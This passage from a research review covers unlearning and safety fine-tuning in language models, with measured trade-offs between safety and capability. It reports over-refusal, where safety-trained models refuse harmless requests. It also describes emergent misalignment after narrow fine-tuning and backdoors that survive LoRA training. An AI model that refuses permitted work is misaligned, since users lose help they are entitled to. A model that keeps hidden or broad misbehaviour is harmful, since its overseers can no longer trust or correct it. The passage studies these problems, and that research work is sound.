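*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for deeper networks. Under four assumptions, the coupling between the gradients of two prompts cannot exceed a weighted inner product of their activations at a middle layer, plus some error terms. Prompts with well-separated activations should therefore barely affect each other, but since this is only an upper limit, prompts with similar activations may or may not affect each other strongly.

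### Over-refusal

Lu and colleagues wanted to explain why safety training leads models to refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then responded safely to more than 90% of toxic prompts. But all three models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. The difference can be subtle. One of their examples contrasts a harmless request from a user who wants "to eliminate jobs at my company" with a harmful one about "terminating people I don't like."

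They then measured how strongly training on one prompt affects the first token of the answer to another. For each pair of prompts, they estimated the overall size of the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the two prompts' logits. They averaged these estimates over samples of 25 toxic, 25 seemingly toxic and 25 ordinary prompts. The estimated effect between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high throughout safety training and changed little.

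The size of a matrix has no sign, so this measure alone doesn't show the direction in which one prompt affects another. Here the direction is fairly clear, because the target for every toxic prompt was a refusal. Even for a question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training.

If coupling causes over-refusal, reducing it should help. Before safety training, Lu and colleagues added a stage that pushed the activations of 500 toxic prompts apart from those of 250 harmless prompts that look toxic. On OR-Bench, a separate set of such harmless prompts, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding the same 250 harmless prompts to the ordinary training mix raised compliance to only 53% and didn't help the other two models. This is stronger evidence than the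 correlation alone. However, the extra stage seemed to lower answer quality, as the 7B model won only 45.8% of comparisons against the version without it, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Over-refusal can be severe in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *R1-ACT* (2025) compares safety treatments on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. After SafeChain, which trains on long chains of thought about safety, the model complied with 98.4% of the harmless prompts on an over-refusal test. It complied with only 66.8% after STAR-1 and 69.6% after the paper's own treatment.

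The refusal rates are lower in *STAR-S* (2026), which uses XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten harmless prompts that look dangerous. A 14-billion-parameter R1 model refused 14.4% of them after STAR-1, 18.8% after a treatment called RealSafe-R1, and only 1.2% after SafeChain. But SafeChain also protects much less against harmful prompts. In the tests of *R1-ACT*, about 61% of a 14-billion-parameter R1 model's answers to such prompts were still unsafe after SafeChain training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also finds that SafeChain causes few needless refusals but gives limited protection. A low refusal rate on harmless prompts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model responds to harmful ones.

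Developers can counter over-refusal without the original training data. *STAR-1* (2025) turned 1,000 harmful requests into 1,000 harmless ones, had the model DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and kept only the answers that got full marks for safety and quality. The medical developer could similarly rewrite the 500 bad prompts, for example by turning a request about exceeding a dose into one about the maximum safe dose. Someone would still have to check the medical answers, and these examples would protect only prompts close to the forget set.

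### Reasoning lost to safety training

Safety training can also damage abilities that seem unrelated to harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-Instruct, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They compared two kinds of example. DirectRefusal examples pair a harmful question with a short, fixed chain of thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long chains of thought.

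They tested the models on two sets of math problems, AIME24 and MATH500, and on GPQA, which has PhD-level multiple-choice questions. They also asked 1,000 harmful questions and had an automatic judge count the harmful answers. All figures are percentages:

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
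| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

After DirectRefusal, the model almost never gave a harmful answer, but it scored lower on all three tests than Qwen had before it was trained to reason. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop there was eight correct answers. The drop on MATH500 is much harder to attribute to chance, since correct answers fell from 458 to 244 out of 500.

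The gradient rule suggests an explanation. Every DirectRefusal example contains the same short thought, so every training step pushes the model to think briefly, which changes weights it also uses for math problems. Huang and colleagues didn't test this directly, but the smaller loss after SafeChain is consistent with it.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more models, measuring reasoning only with GPQA. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.2 points after DirectRefusal but only 1.0 after SafeChain. Another DeepSeek R1 model had written the SafeChain answers, and the researchers conjecture that training on text similar to a model's own output does less damage. But SafeChain also improved safety less, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the model may have kept its reasoning because it changed less. The other model, LIMO32B, lost 8.1 points after SafeChain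 and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Some results suggest that the trade-off between safety and reasoning depends on the training method and examples, although Huang and colleagues describe it as seemingly unavoidable. After the safety training in *AdvChain* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 93.4% on MATH500, up from 92.8%, and lost two points or less on AIME24 and a coding test. *R1-ACT* used 1,000 examples to train a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, whose average reasoning score rose from 36.1 to 36.3. Three of the four scores in that average fell slightly, but the fourth rose enough to offset them.

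But the same R1-ACT model's compliance with harmless prompts on an over-refusal test fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. A developer who tracked only the average reasoning score would have missed this drop.

### Removing refusals in one domain

Some edits are meant to make a model refuse less. A medical chatbot, for example, has to answer questions that a general assistant might decline. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a change stays within one domain. They used an unlearning method to reduce refusals on a single topic in two chat models, then measured refusals on six other topics.

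When the target was a category they call safety, refusals by Mistral-7B changed as follows. The last column shows a second version, for which they added refusals from the other topics and some ordinary harmless examples to the training:

| Refusal rate (%) | Original model | After the edit | With retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
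| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |

Mushtaq and colleagues used negative preference optimization (NPO), which has a bounded loss, but refusals on bias still fell as much as refusals on the target itself. The model's MMLU score fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%. However, they had used a sample of MMLU subjects to decide when to stop training, so a large drop was unlikely.

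The claim that retain data can largely restore the lost refusals holds for cybersecurity on Mistral, but on bias the retain data recovered only 17 of the 57 lost points. In Qwen2.5-7B, cybersecurity refusals fell from 93% to 13% and recovered to 55% with retain data. To build a retain set, a developer also has to know which topics the edit affected. Public safety benchmarks cover the obvious candidates but may miss others.

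A narrower target caused less spread. When Mushtaq and colleagues removed Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity, refusals on safety fell from 94% to 64%, but no other topic changed by more than about six points. This was partly predictable from the original model's activations. At an early layer, the direction for safety overlapped with prompts from all the other topics, while the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety prompts. A developer could make this comparison before editing a model, using around 200 prompts per topic and none of the original data. The evidence that it predicts spread is thin, though, because it comes from only two target topics.

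Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, the name for broad bad behavior that follows training on a narrow task. They measured only whether models refused problematic prompts, whereas most researchers who study emergent misalignment look for harmful answers to harmless questions.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust that second phenomenon is, especially how easily training can reverse it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To track misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini score them. The first round of risky advice produced broad misalignment. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have little effect.

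But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They tested one model and mainly used one dataset. They also reproduced the original spread, so their results cast more doubt on quick repairs than on the damage itself. A developer who tries to repair a model with a few good examples should match them to the bad ones in length and form. Otherwise, an apparent repair may depend on a difference in style.

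### Predicting damage from distance

If overlapping features spread the damage, inputs close to the forget set should suffer most. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for linear regression. They use gradient ascent to delete one example $x_f$ and compare the result with a model retrained without it. The expected extra loss on another training example $x_q$ is proportional to

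$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2,$$

apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Among examples of equal length, one with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted example suffers nine times as much extra loss as one with a similarity of 0.3. The inner product appears squared because the first-order effects, which can raise or lower the loss, nearly cancel when averaged over the noise in the data. What remains is a curvature effect, and it can only raise the loss.

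A similar pattern appeared in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. After gradient ascent on half of the couch images, the classifier's accuracy was 1.3 points below that of a retrained model across all the retained images, but 33.1 points below on the retained couch images. Those couch images make up about half a percent of the retained set, so the loss on them lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

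An edit can spread beyond its target even when retained data is available. Dolgova and Stich analyze a method that trains on random labels for the deleted examples. In a simple classifier, also training on all of the retained data can restore correct predictions on that data, but the classifier can still misclassify new inputs that resemble the deleted examples.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, observed the proximity effect in language models. They removed knowledge about public figures and compared the models' answers before and after. Answers to retained questions changed more when the models' internal representations of those questions were closer to the forget set. Unlearning with NPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on neighboring knowledge from 87.6 to 72.1, but lowered its MMLU score only from 63.3% to 62.8%.

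They used this to decide what to protect. Training more often on the retained examples nearest the forget set raised the score on neighboring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 in one version of their method. The distances changed by only about 1% on average during training, so a developer can calculate them beforehand. Without a retain set, the developer would have to rank public or generated prompts instead, and any neighbor missing from that list would be unprotected.

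Protecting accuracy on examples similar to the edit's target can also undo the edit. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, first made classifiers forget a group of examples (the forget set), then tried to restore accuracy on closely related ones. They constrained the second stage to keep the average loss on the forget set unchanged. The average stayed level, but accuracy on the forget set rose steadily because the classifiers relearned forgotten examples that resembled the restored ones. Higher losses on the other forgotten examples offset this in the average. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by also penalizing changes in how the losses were distributed across the forget set.

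An edit does less damage to topics further from its target, but it still damages them. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) drew 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each from ten topics and ran three unlearning methods on two models. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average perplexity rose 5.20-fold on the forget set, 3.80-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.42-fold on other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. Average perplexity followed the same order for every combination of model and method. With the other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, average perplexity rose at most 1.65-fold on the forget set, so they did less damage but also removed less.

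Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before running an edit. Their auditor is a regression model that predicts the rise in log perplexity on a set of evaluation texts, divided by the rise on the forget set. From the averages above, that ratio would be $\ln 2.42/\ln 5.20\approx0.54$ for unrelated topics. The auditor uses 80 measurements of the two sets, including their lengths and the distance between their average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). This distance was the strongest single predictor. The auditor needs neither gradients nor the edited model.

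The paper's figures conflict, so it is unclear how well the auditor ranks the risks. For UNDIAL, the paper reports a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, but elsewhere it reports 0.59 for Llama under the same test. The corresponding figures for gradient ascent are 0.93 and 0.54.

The auditor can be used without the original training data, but it requires a record of earlier edits. Su and colleagues trained it on the results of 90 forget sets, each of which required a separate run of the same method on the same model. Building such a record could make sense for a company that handles deletion requests every week. A developer planning a single edit would have to make dozens of practice edits first, and the auditor would still predict damage only to texts the developer had thought to supply.

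### Asking a model to forget what it never knew

The choice of forget set can matter as much as the distance to other inputs. *Confess What You Know* tests this with TOFU's invented authors. The experiment uses a model that has learned some facts about 20 of them but not others. One version of the edit applies gradient ascent only to facts the model knows, and the other adds an equal number that it never learned. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the correct answers:

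| | Before | After forgetting known facts | After adding unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Other known facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown facts barely improved the forgetting but did far more damage to everything else. The overlap between the model's answers about other authors and the correct text fell only from 0.64 to 0.61, so much of the extra damage was to the model's confidence and not yet to its wording.

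Splitting the gradient into parts for known and unknown facts shows that the harm came from the unknown ones. Throughout training, their gradient had a much larger inner product with the gradient for retained facts than the gradient for known facts did. Gradient ascent makes the largest updates for improbable answers, and an answer the model never learned is improbable from the start. Because the model has no specific memory of that answer to erase, the updates change features that many answers share.

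In this experiment, the first version of the edit damaged other facts about the same authors only slightly more than facts about different authors. Sharing a subject therefore doesn't guarantee that two facts are close in the way that matters for the gradients, so a developer who judges closeness by topic alone could protect the wrong facts.

A larger comparison in the same paper covers three ways of building a forget set without the original data. The cosine similarity between the gradient for unknown facts and the gradient for retained ones was 0.84, 0.46 and 0.28, and the loss on retained facts rose by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. The loss rose more when the similarity was higher, as the inner-product rule predicts, but three forget sets can't establish a general law.

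The method with the lowest overlap first questions the model about a subject. It breaks the answers into single facts, asks follow-up questions, and keeps only the facts that the model states consistently across several samples. GPT-4o helps organize the facts, but the method uses none of the original training data.

The medical developer could apply the last of those steps by sampling the original model several times on each of the 500 prompts and dropping any bad answer that the model doesn't tend to repeat.

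## Limiting how far the weights move

A developer can try to limit collateral damage by keeping the edited weights close to the original ones, which doesn't require listing any inputs to protect. This assumes that a small change in the weights causes a small change in behavior, but two edits that move the weights equally far can do very different amounts of damage.

### Why distance can mislead

Let $\delta=\theta-\theta^*$ be the movement away from the original weights. If the original model already does as well as it can on the data worth preserving, the gradient of the loss on that data is zero, and a small movement raises the loss by roughly

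$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It measures curvature, or how sharply the loss rises in each direction.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and an edit moves them by $a$ and $b$. The loss on the preserved data rises by $\frac12(100a^2+b^2)$, so it is 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. The unwanted behavior disappears once $a+b=1$. Many edits satisfy that condition, including these two:

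| Edit | $a$ | $b$ | Distance moved | Rise in preserved loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 12.6 |
| Least harmful | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The shortest edit does about 25 times as much damage as the longer one.

Distance can be a poor guide to forgetting in large models too. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on programming problems. Two of their runs moved the weights by almost the same distance, 0.54 and 0.55. Scores on other tasks fell by an average of 11.2% in the run that used heavy weight decay and dropout (two standard restraints on training), but rose by 1.9% in the run that skipped the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

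### Penalties on movement

The simplest restraint adds the squared distance from the original weights to the loss $L_{\text{edit}}$ that drives the edit:

$$L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2.$$

A penalty on the squared distance from the original weights needs only a frozen copy of those weights. It would stop the endless drift of gradient ascent in the logistic-regression setting, because the squared distance eventually outgrows any gain from moving further. But the penalty treats all directions alike, so in the two-weight example it favors the shortest edit. When Sanyal and colleagues added it to their fine-tuning of ResNet-18, accuracy on the original task was 34.8%, up from 19.6% without the penalty but still about half of the original model's.

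Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which dates from 2017, gives each weight its own penalty:

$$L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\theta_k^*)^2,\qquad F_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_k}\right)^2\right].$$

The importance $F_k$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is large if a small change in weight $k$ would strongly affect the probabilities of the model's answers. In a well-trained model, it approximates the curvature of the loss. With importances of 100 and 1, EWC would favor the least harmful edit in the table.

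*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the Bayesian reasoning behind the formula. The old training data makes some weight values more probable than others, and EWC approximates this distribution with a bell curve centered on $\theta^*$. The curve is narrower for weights that the data determines more precisely, so EWC penalizes changes to them more heavily. The usual diagonal version ignores interactions between weights, so it can miss cases where two changes are harmless separately but harmful together.

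*Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that EWC works significantly better when it penalizes changes to each weight according to that weight's importance than when it applies the same penalty to every weight. But the importance values are difficult for the medical developer to compute.

### Estimating importance without the data

The expectation in $F_k$ is over the original training data. The model can generate the answers $y$, but computing $F_k$ still requires a source of inputs $x$.

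*Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) uses the forget set for this because no other data is available in its setting. For the medical developer, the 500 bad examples would show which weights affect dangerous advice, but not which ones the model needs for translation or arithmetic.

Public text is a broader substitute for the original training data. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) estimate curvature from a small amount of surrogate data, and only for the small set of added weights they train. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on math, the resulting penalty gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than methods that ignore curvature. The estimate still reflects only the abilities the surrogate data covers.

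A company could also solve the problem by publishing precomputed curvature with a model's weights, as Sliwa and colleagues point out. *Fishers for Free?* suggests a way to do this with little extra computation, using the running average of each weight's squared gradient that common training algorithms already keep. A penalty that used this average in place of the Fisher information also beat the unweighted one. Publishing the average would show outsiders which weights matter without giving them the training text.

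*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* tries to recover the curvature from the forget set alone. In it, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) start from a known formula for deleting examples from a classifier with trained weights $w^*$:

$$w=w^*+H_r^{-1}\nabla_f.$$

Here $\nabla_f$ is the gradient of the loss on the examples to be deleted, and $H_r$ is the Hessian of the loss on all the remaining data. Multiplying by the inverse of $H_r$ shortens the step in directions to which the remaining data is sensitive. (The full method also adds random noise to hide traces of the deleted examples.)

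To estimate $H_r$ without the remaining data, they nudge the weights by many random amounts $\delta$. At the end of training, the gradients for the deleted and remaining examples cancel, so each nudge changes the loss on the remaining data by about

$$-\nabla_f^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_r\delta.$$

They could solve for $H_r$ if they knew this change for enough nudges, but they don't, so they use the change in loss on the forget set instead. If the two changes never differ by more than $\epsilon$, the error in the estimated Hessian is at most $2\epsilon\sqrt d/(d+2)$, where $d$ is the number of weights.

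All of this therefore depends on $\epsilon$ being small. Ahmed and colleagues argue that both changes approach zero as the nudges shrink. But the curvature term approaches zero faster, so the difference between the two changes would have to be small even compared with that term. This is more plausible when the forget set is a random sample of the training data, as in their experiments, than when it consists of 500 unusually bad answers.

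In those experiments, the method worked well with up to 10% of the training set deleted, but not with 15%. The model was a linear classifier trained on image features from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and the deleted examples were chosen at random. With 5% deleted, the edited classifier matched a retrained one. With 10% deleted, its test accuracy was 70%, compared with 72% after retraining and 52% after gradient ascent. With 15% deleted, its accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 73% after retraining.

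The guarantees cover linear classifiers with a convex loss, for which any local minimum is also a global minimum. Ahmed and colleagues extend the method to a neural network by replacing its last few layers with a linear approximation. A full language model is far outside this class, and its Hessian would be too large to store. With a billion weights, the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries.

### Low-rank adaptation

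Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) dates from 2021. It saves memory by freezing each original weight matrix $W_0$ and training only a small addition:

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank $r$ of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The addition can change the layer's output along at most $r$ directions, but nothing limits how large the change is. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, analyze a simplified model in which forgetting can set in abruptly as the addition grows or the network gets deeper.

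LoRA's reputation as a safeguard comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). After fine-tuning on programming instructions, models scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. After fine-tuning on math, the scores were almost the same, at 0.567 and 0.559. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so the protection doesn't come only from learning less. But at high learning rates, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning.

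Results from 2026 are just as mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a series of tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA learned so much less that its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA forgot slightly more than full fine-tuning in one setting (6.6 against 5.3) and much less in another (0.4 against 2.7).

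Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) contradict the 2024 claim in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, and LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA. That could explain why LoRA learned less, but it less easily explains why LoRA forgot more.

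A badly chosen learning rate can make any method look worse, which matters in the dispute over whether LoRA is safer than training every weight. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and five related methods and repeated each run three times. Of the six, LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. They didn't include full fine-tuning, so their results can't settle the dispute.

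They also tested whether the size of a change determines how much the model forgets. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, some much stronger than others. They reversed the changes in the strongest, middle or weakest components of the original matrices and measured how much forgetting remained. Reversing the changes in the strongest components reduced forgetting most for all six methods, even in some cases where those changes were smaller than the others. This is further evidence that the directions in which an edit moves the weights matter more than how far it moves them.

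LoRA often reduces forgetting, but a developer can't rely on it. It may also preserve the behavior the edit is meant to remove. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular phrase. Later training on an ordinary task often overwrites a backdoor if it changes every weight, but often leaves the backdoor in place if it uses LoRA. The medical developer would be targeting the bad behavior directly, which should work better, but would still need to check that the dangerous advice was gone.

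### Averaging the weights and training more slowly

Weight averaging, known as WiSE-FT since 2021, limits the movement after training. The developer edits the model without restraint and then moves the weights part of the way back:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta^*+\alpha\,\theta.$$

If the losses on the old and new tasks are both quadratic along the line between the original and edited models, moving the weights only halfway causes a quarter of the damage on the old task and keeps three quarters of the gain on the new one.

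Sanyal and colleagues compared several restraints by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on 395,000 math examples. Their own method, FLOW, gives more weight to examples that the original model finds easy. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Math (the target) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.0 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.0 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| Squared-distance penalty | 66.9 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
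| LoRA | 63.8 | 51.0 | 34.0 |
| Halfway average | 57.0 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| FLOW | 65.6 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

The halfway average kept 76% of the gain in math with 17% of the loss in programming, fairly close to the quadratic prediction. The squared-distance penalty, the oldest and simplest of these methods, barely reduced the math gain and prevented most of the programming loss. It did much better here than on ResNet-18, so one experiment is a poor basis for ranking the methods.

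The target here was a new skill. Partial success may be less acceptable when removing a behavior, because a model that still gives a quarter of its dangerous advice is not safe, while three quarters of an improvement in math is still useful. The medical developer could test many values of $\alpha$ on the 500 prompts without further training and keep the smallest one that removes the bad answers.

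A lower learning rate makes each step smaller. Marek and colleagues trained very small models on English text and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lower learning rates in the second stage caused less forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Once the steps were small enough, halving the rate made training follow almost the same path through the weights in twice as many steps, with no further benefit.

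Up to that point, lowering the learning rate can prevent much of the damage to other abilities. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on programming problems lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores on other tasks by 34.7% on average. With a learning rate 200 times lower, they fell by only 1.6%, and the programming score rose slightly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had lowered it. A more elaborate method may therefore look better partly because it was compared with a badly tuned baseline.

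### Choosing gentler training targets

An edit also moves the weights less if the original model already finds its training targets likely. FLOW gives each example the weight

$$w_i=\exp(-\ell_i/\tau),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the original model's loss on the example and $\tau$ is the median of these losses. An example with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, and one with three times the median gets 0.05. The developer calculates the weights once, before training, and needs no other data. For a simple linear model, Sanyal and colleagues prove that this nearly stalls training in one direction, which stops the weights from moving all the way to the best solution for the new task.

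FLOW can also be combined with other restraints. Adding it to LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, raised the MMLU score from 44.3% to 47.7% and the math score from 60.4% to 61.5%.

Wu and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual tokens. Their method, selective token masking, ignores the loss on every token whose perplexity exceeds 2.5. A token's perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gives it, so these are the tokens with a probability below 0.4. The masking excluded 20% to 24% of the tokens in their training answers.

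Ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma 2 2B on programming problems lowered performance on other tasks by an average of 38.2%, while fine-tuning with the surprising tokens masked raised it by 0.4%. Masking a random quarter of the tokens limited the drop to 8.6%, so much of the benefit may come simply from training on fewer tokens. Masking the surprising tokens had a much smaller advantage at the lowest learning rate tested, where ordinary fine-tuning caused a drop of only 4.7%.

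FLOW and token masking make a model more likely to give the answers it is trained on, so the medical developer can't use them on the bad answers. The original model may supply better answers. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each programming problem and kept the correct ones. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on these raised its scores on other tasks by 3.1% and its programming score by 1.6%. If the medical model gives a safe answer one time in ten, 32 samples will include at least one safe answer 97% of the time. But a physician would have to check up to 16,000 answers for 500 prompts.

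The physician could instead write a short correction for each prompt and let the model rephrase it in its own style. Wu and colleagues also tested rephrasing, which took about half an hour of computing instead of 17 hours for Llama on the programming problems. Rephrasing can introduce errors, so the physician would have to check the result.

Even with safe answers, these methods may prevent the change the developer wants. In the chest-pain example, the original model advises calling an ambulance with probability 0.1. If that low probability comes from the word "call", the word's perplexity is 10, and token masking would skip it. The model would then learn the easy words around the correction but not the correction itself. FLOW would give little weight to the prompts on which safe advice is least likely, which may be the most dangerous ones. The developer could exempt the decisive words from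 masking, but the weights would then move further. Training on the model's own safe answers without masking or reweighting would also avoid the problem.

In *Learning from the Undesirable*, Nam, Kim and Jeong (2026) restrain the model's internal activations instead of its weights or training targets. At each training step, they simulate a harmful update by taking one step of gradient ascent on the loss for the wanted answers, using a temporary addition to the network. They then penalize the squared difference between the activations with and without the addition. This favors weights for which a harmful update would barely change the activations. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average math score of 60.5. After training on about 3,000 general instructions, it scored 60.3 with the penalty and 56.6 without it. Like FLOW, the method needs acceptable answers but no original data.

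### Whether edits reach the right weights

If a developer knew which weights held the unwanted knowledge, the edit could change only those. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which these weights are known. They continued training language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of invented people. Most of each model's weights were available to store these details, but training on one group of people could change only the 5% of them chosen at random for that group. Three groups made up the forget set and another three the retain set.

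They then ran unlearning methods and tested how well the weight changes indicated where the forgotten details were stored, on a scale where 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 means chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO (a variant of negative preference optimization), scored 0.515, even though it had removed the addresses from the model's answers almost completely. Two methods that choose in advance which parts of the network to edit did no better.

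For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave the true locations to a simple method that combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. It scored 0.915 and preserved the retained details better than the other methods. The researchers also retrained the edited models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten email addresses would return. The model edited with the true locations leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licenses.

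Precise targeting could therefore reduce both collateral damage and the risk that removed knowledge returns. But nobody knows which weights store a given piece of knowledge in an ordinary model, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that models may not store knowledge in clearly separate places. LACUNA concentrates knowledge artificially, so knowing its location may help less in other models.

### Leaving the weights alone

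The developer can avoid any damage to the weights by screening users' questions. *CURaTE* trains a separate small model to turn questions into embeddings, placing questions with the same meaning close together and questions that merely look alike apart. It stores an embedding for each request to forget something. It then compares each new question with the stored embeddings and refuses to answer if the similarity to the closest match exceeds a set threshold. Training the small model requires neither the forget set nor a retain set.

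After three rounds of requests to forget some of TOFU's invented authors, the overlap between answers about those authors and the correct text fell from 0.51 to 0.04. The overlap for retained authors fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and scores on real authors and world facts didn't change. In a separate test on questions about real people, processing a batch of requests from three people took 0.04 seconds on average, and screening added 0.01 seconds to each question.

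Screening can still cause something much like over-refusal. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score on similar-looking questions the system should have answered fell from 0.70 to 0.59. Across the paper's four benchmarks, about one refusal in ten was a mistake, and about 7% of the questions the system should have refused got through. *CURaTE* doesn't fully test deliberate attempts to evade the screen, or the thousands or millions of requests a large service might receive.

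The unwanted knowledge also remains in the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the screen. This matters less to the medical developer, who controls the service and could have a screen running within minutes. But the screen can only refuse to answer, so a user with chest pain would no longer get dangerous advice but still wouldn't be told to call an ambulance.

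## Steering a weight edit away from directions in use

A developer can also calculate a weight change without training the model, choosing the change that least disturbs the model's internal activity on ordinary text. This approach, known as direct weight editing, began as a way to correct facts, such as who holds an office. It needs none of the original training data, but it does need a sample of text to represent everything worth preserving, and the choice of sample can determine whether the edited model can still do math.

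### Keys, values and the constrained update

Each block of a typical language model contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. The first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the model's internal state into a long list of activations called the key, $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value, $v=Wk$, which the block adds back to the internal state. When the input contains "the Eiffel Tower", the key at the last word encodes the subject, and the value can add the information that the tower is in Paris.

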